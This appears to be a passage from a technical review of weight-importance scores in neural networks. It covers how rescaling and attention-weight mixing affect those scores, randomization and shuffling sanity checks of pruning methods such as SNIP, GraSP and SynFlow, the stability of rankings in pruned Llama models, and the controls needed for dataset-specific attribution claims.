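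Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of Fisher scores, because the factor of c² cancels. Selective Synaptic Dampening relies on this ratio, so it would shrink the same weights by the same proportions in two rescaled versions of a network, and the resulting networks would still give the same outputs as each other.

Rescaling also leaves the penalty in elastic weight consolidation unchanged. Multiplying a weight by c divides its Fisher information F by c², but it multiplies the squared distance for an equivalent change in the weight by c², so their product stays the same.

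Rescaling can also change scores that don't use gradients. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) notes that rescaling affects magnitude pruning, and proposes a pruning score that rescaling does not change. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of ReLU units scored by the variance of their activations. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights solves this, because the changes in the two factors cancel.

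### Whether a single weight is a meaningful unit

Attention also allows rewriting that mixes weights together. Suppose a head computes two values, v₁ and v₂, and its output weights are 3 and 1, so the output is 3v₁ + v₂. We can change the value weights so that the head computes v₁ + v₂ and v₂ instead, and change the output weights to 3 and −2. The output is the same for every input:

3(v₁ + v₂) − 2v₂ = 3v₁ + v₂

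If v₁ = v₂ = 1, the output is 4. The products of output weight and gradient were 3 and 1 before the rewrite and are 6 and −2 after it. In both versions, each product equals the amount the output falls when that output weight is deleted. Deleting the second weight therefore lowers the output by 1 in the first version and raises it by 2 in the second. The scores differ because deleting the second weight is a different intervention in each version.

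Mixing also changes the ratio of a weight's squared gradients between two datasets. The gradient of the output with respect to each output weight is the value that the weight multiplies. If v₁ = v₂ = 1 on the target data, and v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3 on the reference data, the first output weight has a gradient of 1 on both, so the ratio of its squared gradients is 1. After mixing, its gradient is 2 on the target data and 4 on the reference data, so the ratio is 4/16, or one quarter.

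The signed products sum to 4 in both versions, but their absolute values sum to 4 in the first and 8 in the second. The sum of weight times gradient over all of a head's output weights does not change under any such mixing. It equals the derivative with respect to a multiplier on the whole head, which is the score Michel and colleagues used. Kim's norm products do change under mixing, and balancing does not remove the ambiguity. Attribution patching of a whole head is unaffected, because it sums signed products over the entries of the head's vector.

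*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies which changes to an attention layer's weights leave its function unchanged. In the original form of attention, one can reorder the heads. Within each head, one can also apply any invertible linear map to the queries and compensate for it in the keys, and do the same with the values and outputs. For almost all weights, no other changes preserve the layer's function.

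Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the position in the text. Mixing the entries of the queries and keys then preserves the function only if it rotates and scales each pair as a unit. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this reduces the count of numbers that can be chosen freely in the mixing from 128², or 16,384, to 128 for a head with 128 entries. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict how the values and outputs can be mixed, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to find rotations that make a language model easier to compress.

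Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common tool for fine-tuning, have the same ambiguity. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. Some methods pair each column of the first matrix with the matching row of the second, then rank the pairs to decide which to remove. Kim proves that mixing the pairs, which leaves the full product unchanged, can make the removal of a given pair change the product by an arbitrarily large amount.

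Importance is better defined for hidden ReLU units than for the individual weights entering them. Mixing two units generally changes the network's function, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. For example, if v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, then ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂) is 1, but ReLU(v₁ + v₂) is 0. We can still rescale or reorder units without changing the function, but deleting a particular unit has the same effect before and after. The same is not true of deleting a single weight entering the unit, because rotating the vectors passed between layers, as SliceGPT does, mixes those weights.

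Whether a single weight is a meaningful unit therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to store a model with fewer nonzero numbers has to choose which weights in that particular file to set to zero, and the collapse that Datta and colleagues caused by zeroing about 1,500 weights is a fact about the models as stored. But the positions of those weights would not identify the same parts of an equivalent model with mixed weights. Claims about what the learned function depends on are safer when they concern whole heads or hidden units, and when the score doesn't change under the rewritings that those parts allow.

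## Shuffling and randomization tests of weight scores

A weight score can be identical in every equivalent version of a network and still be unrelated to what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps for this by randomizing weights and labels, and in 2020 two groups ran similar tests on the scores used for pruning. Both concentrated on methods that prune a network before training it, such as SNIP. These methods score the random starting weights, remove the lowest-scoring ones, and then train the rest, with the aim of avoiding the computation needed to train the full network.

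### GraSP

Both groups also tested GraSP (Wang, Zhang and Grosse, 2020), which tries to keep the weights that help a pruned network learn quickly. In a very small training step, the loss falls in proportion to the sum of the squared gradients, gᵀg. Frankle and colleagues explain how the score follows from this. If pruning changes the weights by δ, then gᵀg changes by approximately 2δᵀHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Removing weight i alone means setting δᵢ to −wᵢ. Leaving out the factor of 2 gives

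score of wᵢ = −wᵢ × (Hg)ᵢ

GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores, because the remaining network should then have larger gradients and learn faster. But a larger gradient can also mean that the network is further from a solution. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 3)² and w is 1. The gradient is −2 and the second derivative is 1, so the score is 2. Setting w to zero raises the squared gradient from 4 to 9, which is an improvement by GraSP's criterion, but also raises the loss from 2 to 4.5.

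### Scoring weights on corrupted data

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, computed the scores on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They gave every image a random label and scrambled its pixels, using a different order for each image. They then trained the pruned networks on the real images. Besides SNIP and GraSP, they tested the lottery-ticket method, which trains the full network, removes the smallest weights and resets the others to their starting values.

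The researchers removed 90%, 95% or 98% of the weights from VGG19 and ResNet32. Networks pruned with corrupted data were about as accurate as those pruned with real data. In a second test, the researchers moved the surviving connections to random positions within their layers, and accuracy again did not fall. The results were similar on CIFAR-100.

If neither the data nor the positions matter, a simple formula should work as well as a score. Su and colleagues kept a share of each layer's weights that shrinks with depth. For ResNet32, the share is proportional to k² + k, where k is the layer's position counted from the output. Within each layer, they chose the weights at random. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, compared with 93.7% for the full VGG19 and 94.6% for the full ResNet32:

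| Pruning method | VGG19, 90% removed | VGG19, 95% | VGG19, 98% | ResNet32, 90% | ResNet32, 95% | ResNet32, 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 93.7 | 93.4 | 81.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 87.9 |
| GraSP | 93.0 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 89.2 |
| Lottery ticket | 93.7 | 93.4 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Random, shares from the formula | 93.8 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Random, nearly equal shares | 91.3 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 86.5 |

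Random pruning did as well as pruning by score when the layer shares were right, but clearly worse when all the convolutional layers had the same share. The formula was not always best. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet32, it beat GraSP by 4.5 percentage points with 98% of the weights removed, but was one point behind with 90% removed.

### Shuffling within layers

Frankle and colleagues tested SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, all applied before training. They used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and, for some of the tests, ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They focused on pruning levels at which magnitude pruning after training does not reduce accuracy. At these levels, up to 73.8% of the weights are removed in ResNet-20, 93.1% in VGG-16, 96.5% in ResNet-18 and 67.2% in ResNet-50.

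Pruning by score did work better than pruning at random over the whole network. SNIP and SynFlow could each remove 59% of VGG-16's weights without reducing its accuracy, while random pruning could remove only 20%. ResNet-50 reached 73.9% accuracy after SNIP removed 60% of its weights and 73.4% after GraSP did, compared with 76.2% for the full network.

Three tests examined where this advantage came from:

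- **Shuffling.** The researchers moved each layer's surviving connections to random positions in the same layer. Accuracy stayed the same or rose for every method.
- **New starting weights.** They kept the positions but drew new random values for the surviving weights. Accuracy did not change.
- **Inversion.** They removed the weights that each method ranked as most important. Accuracy fell for magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow, but not for GraSP.

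The inversion result for SNIP is compatible with the shuffling result, because reversing the ranking also changes how many weights each layer loses. For GraSP, the inversion result undermines the method's rationale, because keeping the weights that supposedly slow learning the most worked just as well.

Shuffling improved SynFlow on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 when very few weights remained. SynFlow tends to remove whole filters. Once it has deleted some of a filter's outgoing weights, the incoming weights lie on fewer paths through the network, so they score lower in the next round. At the highest level of pruning that can preserve accuracy, SynFlow removed 69% of the filters in ResNet-18, compared with 32% for SNIP. Shuffling reduced SynFlow's figure to 3.5%.

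### What the scores contributed

Suppose SNIP, which scores weights before training, keeps 100 of a layer's 1,000 weights. Shuffling also keeps 100 weights in that layer but chooses them at random. If the trained network is equally accurate, SNIP's choice of positions was no better than random, and its scores were useful only for deciding how many weights to prune from each layer.

This is plausible because the starting weights in a layer are random draws from the same distribution, and no filter has specialized yet. The conservation law that Tanaka and colleagues proved may also explain why corrupted data did no harm. Changing the images or labels changes the total score that the layers share, but every layer's average changes by the same factor, so a single threshold still removes roughly the same share of each layer as before.

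Even the share of weights removed from each layer does not have to be exact. In ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the early layers' weights and GraSP removed more than 60%, yet all the methods had accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

### After training

Frankle and colleagues repeated the tests on trained networks. They scored the trained weights, pruned the network and then trained it again with the full schedule. The table shows how shuffling within layers affected the final accuracy:

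| Score | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| SNIP | Slightly lower | About the same | Lower |
| GraSP | The same | Higher with fewer weights removed | Lower with very few weights left |
| SynFlow | Higher | Lower with many weights removed | Lower with many weights removed |

Magnitude pruning depended on the choice of individual weights. ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy with 73.8% of its weights removed, but after shuffling it did so only up to 49%. This dependence appeared early in training, after about 5,000 of 62,560 steps for ResNet-20 and 4,000 of 78,200 for ResNet-18. For the gradient scores, the effect of shuffling varied with the network.

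The tests before training therefore don't show that weight times gradient cannot identify important weights in a trained network. After training, one filter may detect edges while another in the same layer does little, so it matters which one a method removes. Molchanov and colleagues' gradient score closely matched the measured effects of removing filters from a trained ResNet-101.

The shuffling tests also measured accuracy after retraining, which can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. A score could therefore correctly predict the immediate damage from deletion and still show no advantage in these tests.

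Su and colleagues also tested a method that removes the smallest weights from a trained network and continues training the rest from their learned values. With 90% of ResNet32's weights removed, accuracy was 94.1%. It fell to 93.0% when the pruning stage used only half the data, and to 92.4% when the researchers shuffled the learned values among the surviving connections. These results show that the learned values are useful, but they reveal little about the choice of connections, because shuffling left the connections in place and halving the data could change both the connections and their values. The method ranks weights by magnitude, so the experiment did not test a gradient score.

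### A method that passes the tests

A method can pass the tests even before training. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) argue that SNIP and GraSP fail because they score each weight separately and ignore interactions. On an untrained VGG-16, both methods often did worse than the lottery-ticket method, and sometimes worse than magnitude pruning, on the objectives that SNIP and GraSP approximate.

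Concrete Ticket Search freezes the weights and learns a probability of keeping each one. At every step, it draws a random mask from these probabilities, runs the masked network and adjusts all the probabilities together. The mask's values are close to, but not exactly, 0 or 1, so gradients can pass through them. The best version adjusts the probabilities to bring the masked network's predictions closer to those of the full network. At the end, it keeps the weights with the highest probabilities.

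On ResNet-20 and VGG-16, shuffling within layers and inversion both lowered the accuracy of networks pruned this way. The main version prunes after a short period of training, but a version applied to the untrained network also passed these tests, and new starting weights lowered its accuracy too. A method can therefore prune before training without failing as SNIP and GraSP do. Arora and Teuscher also list Gem-Miner, an earlier method from 2022 that learns a mask, as passing.

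With 1.44% of its weights left, ResNet-20 reached 80.3% accuracy when pruned with Concrete Ticket Search, compared with 70.2% for SynFlow, 67.7% for SNIP and 62.6% for GraSP. Part of the gap may come from timing, because Concrete Ticket Search pruned after 7.5 passes through the data and the others pruned before training. Concrete Ticket Search and SynFlow removed similar shares of the weights in each layer, which suggests that the choice of individual weights also contributed. Concrete Ticket Search uses gradients to search for a good combination of weights, so its success does not show that scoring weights one at a time works.

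### Stability of rankings in language models

Pruning can also change the importance of the weights that remain. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They scored attention heads and feed-forward channels in two ways, by summing the absolute values of weight times gradient and by summing empirical Fisher scores. After pruning, they scored the surviving heads and channels again on the same data and compared each layer's new ranking with its old one.

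The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10% of the model pruned, and 0.69 to 0.77 with 50% pruned. Parts in the top and bottom fifths of the ranking were the most likely to stay in the same fifth, and those in the middle moved most.

Some of this pattern would appear with any noisy ranking. A head in the top fifth can leave it only by falling, while one in the middle can rise or fall. Heavy pruning also removes the lowest-ranked parts, which leaves scores that are closer together, so the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more. Still, the results are a reason to recompute scores during heavy pruning. They do not show that the scores are accurate, because a score that depended only on a head's position in the file would be perfectly stable.

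The researchers then trained the pruned models to recover their abilities. Using the same loss for scoring and recovery brought no detectable benefit. Scores computed on mathematics problems, alone or mixed with general text, were a better basis for pruning than scores computed on general text alone. By contrast, even scrambled images worked for scoring untrained image networks.

### Tests of dataset-specific scores

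Scores meant to find the weights that matter for one dataset need similar tests. None of the studies of such scores discussed above seems to have repeated its method on an untrained network or with permuted labels. They used other controls, such as the random filters and separately collected images in Levin and colleagues' experiments.

A claim that certain weights matter for a dataset needs several controls, because each rules out a different mistake:

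| Control | How to run it | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Repeat the scoring on several networks with random weights | Training produced the pattern, when the architecture and the inputs alone produce it |
| Permuted labels | Shuffle the correct answers, or shuffle which examples count as target data | The weights are specific to this dataset, when other labels or groupings select similar ones |
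| Random weights | Change the same number of weights anywhere in the network | The weights are special, when changing any others does as much |
| Within-layer shuffle | Change the same number of random weights in each layer | The individual weights matter, when only the number changed in each layer matters |
| Magnitude-matched weights | Change other weights of similar size in the same layers | The gradient found the weights, when their size would have been enough |
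| Held-out data | Score on some examples and measure the effect on others | The weights matter for this kind of data, when they matter only for the examples scored |
| Equivalent rewriting | Rescale the network without changing its outputs, then score again | The ranking describes the learned function, when it depends on how the file stores it |

An untrained network performs at chance, so removing weights cannot show which ones its accuracy depends on. A comparison with a trained network therefore has to use the scores themselves, such as the difference between target and reference scores in each layer. These differences can arise without learning, because the gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. If the target photographs are brighter than the reference photographs, first-layer weights may score higher on the target photographs even in a random network.

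When researchers shuffle the labels, they should compare rankings rather than raw scores, because a trained network has much larger gradients when the labels are wrong. The true Fisher score doesn't use the dataset's labels, so shuffling them cannot change it. For this score, researchers can instead pool the target and reference examples and divide them at random many times. If the real division yields 1,000 selected weights and random divisions typically yield 900, most of the selection is probably noise.

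Comparing a score with a random choice of weights from the whole network can make the score look better than it is. Suppose that zeroing any 1,000 weights in the last layer breaks a model. A score that selects 1,000 weights there will look far better than a random choice that puts only ten in that layer, even if the score selects arbitrarily within the layer. Datta and colleagues found most of their critical weights in the last layers, so shuffling scores within each layer would be especially informative for their result. It would also be useful for the filters that Levin and colleagues studied, since the most salient filters for misclassified images tended to be in deeper layers.

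*Mechanistic Unlearning* compared its selection with random components that had the same number of weights. It also tested random feed-forward layers, which helps show whether the result depends on the particular layers chosen or only on their type. Grundy's random genes, matched for expression, are the input equivalent of random weights matched for magnitude.

Researchers also need to check what else removing the weights affects. Levin and colleagues found that removing salient filters lowers a network's confidence on correctly classified images too, so a drop in confidence alone doesn't show that those filters cause mistakes. In language models, worse answers to mathematics problems may not mean that the deleted weights were specific to mathematics. When Salim and colleagues pruned 30% of the larger Llama model, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while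 its knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. A model pruned this way may still be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the required form.

Agreement between two scoring methods cannot replace these controls. Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking one attribution method against another is circular, because neither provides the true location of the knowledge. In their experiment, they chose the locations before training and checked that a classifier could barely distinguish the planted weights from the others (it scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing). For existing unlearning methods, they also compared each weight's change with its change in a model trained without planted locations. This helps exclude changes the method would make wherever the knowledge was stored.
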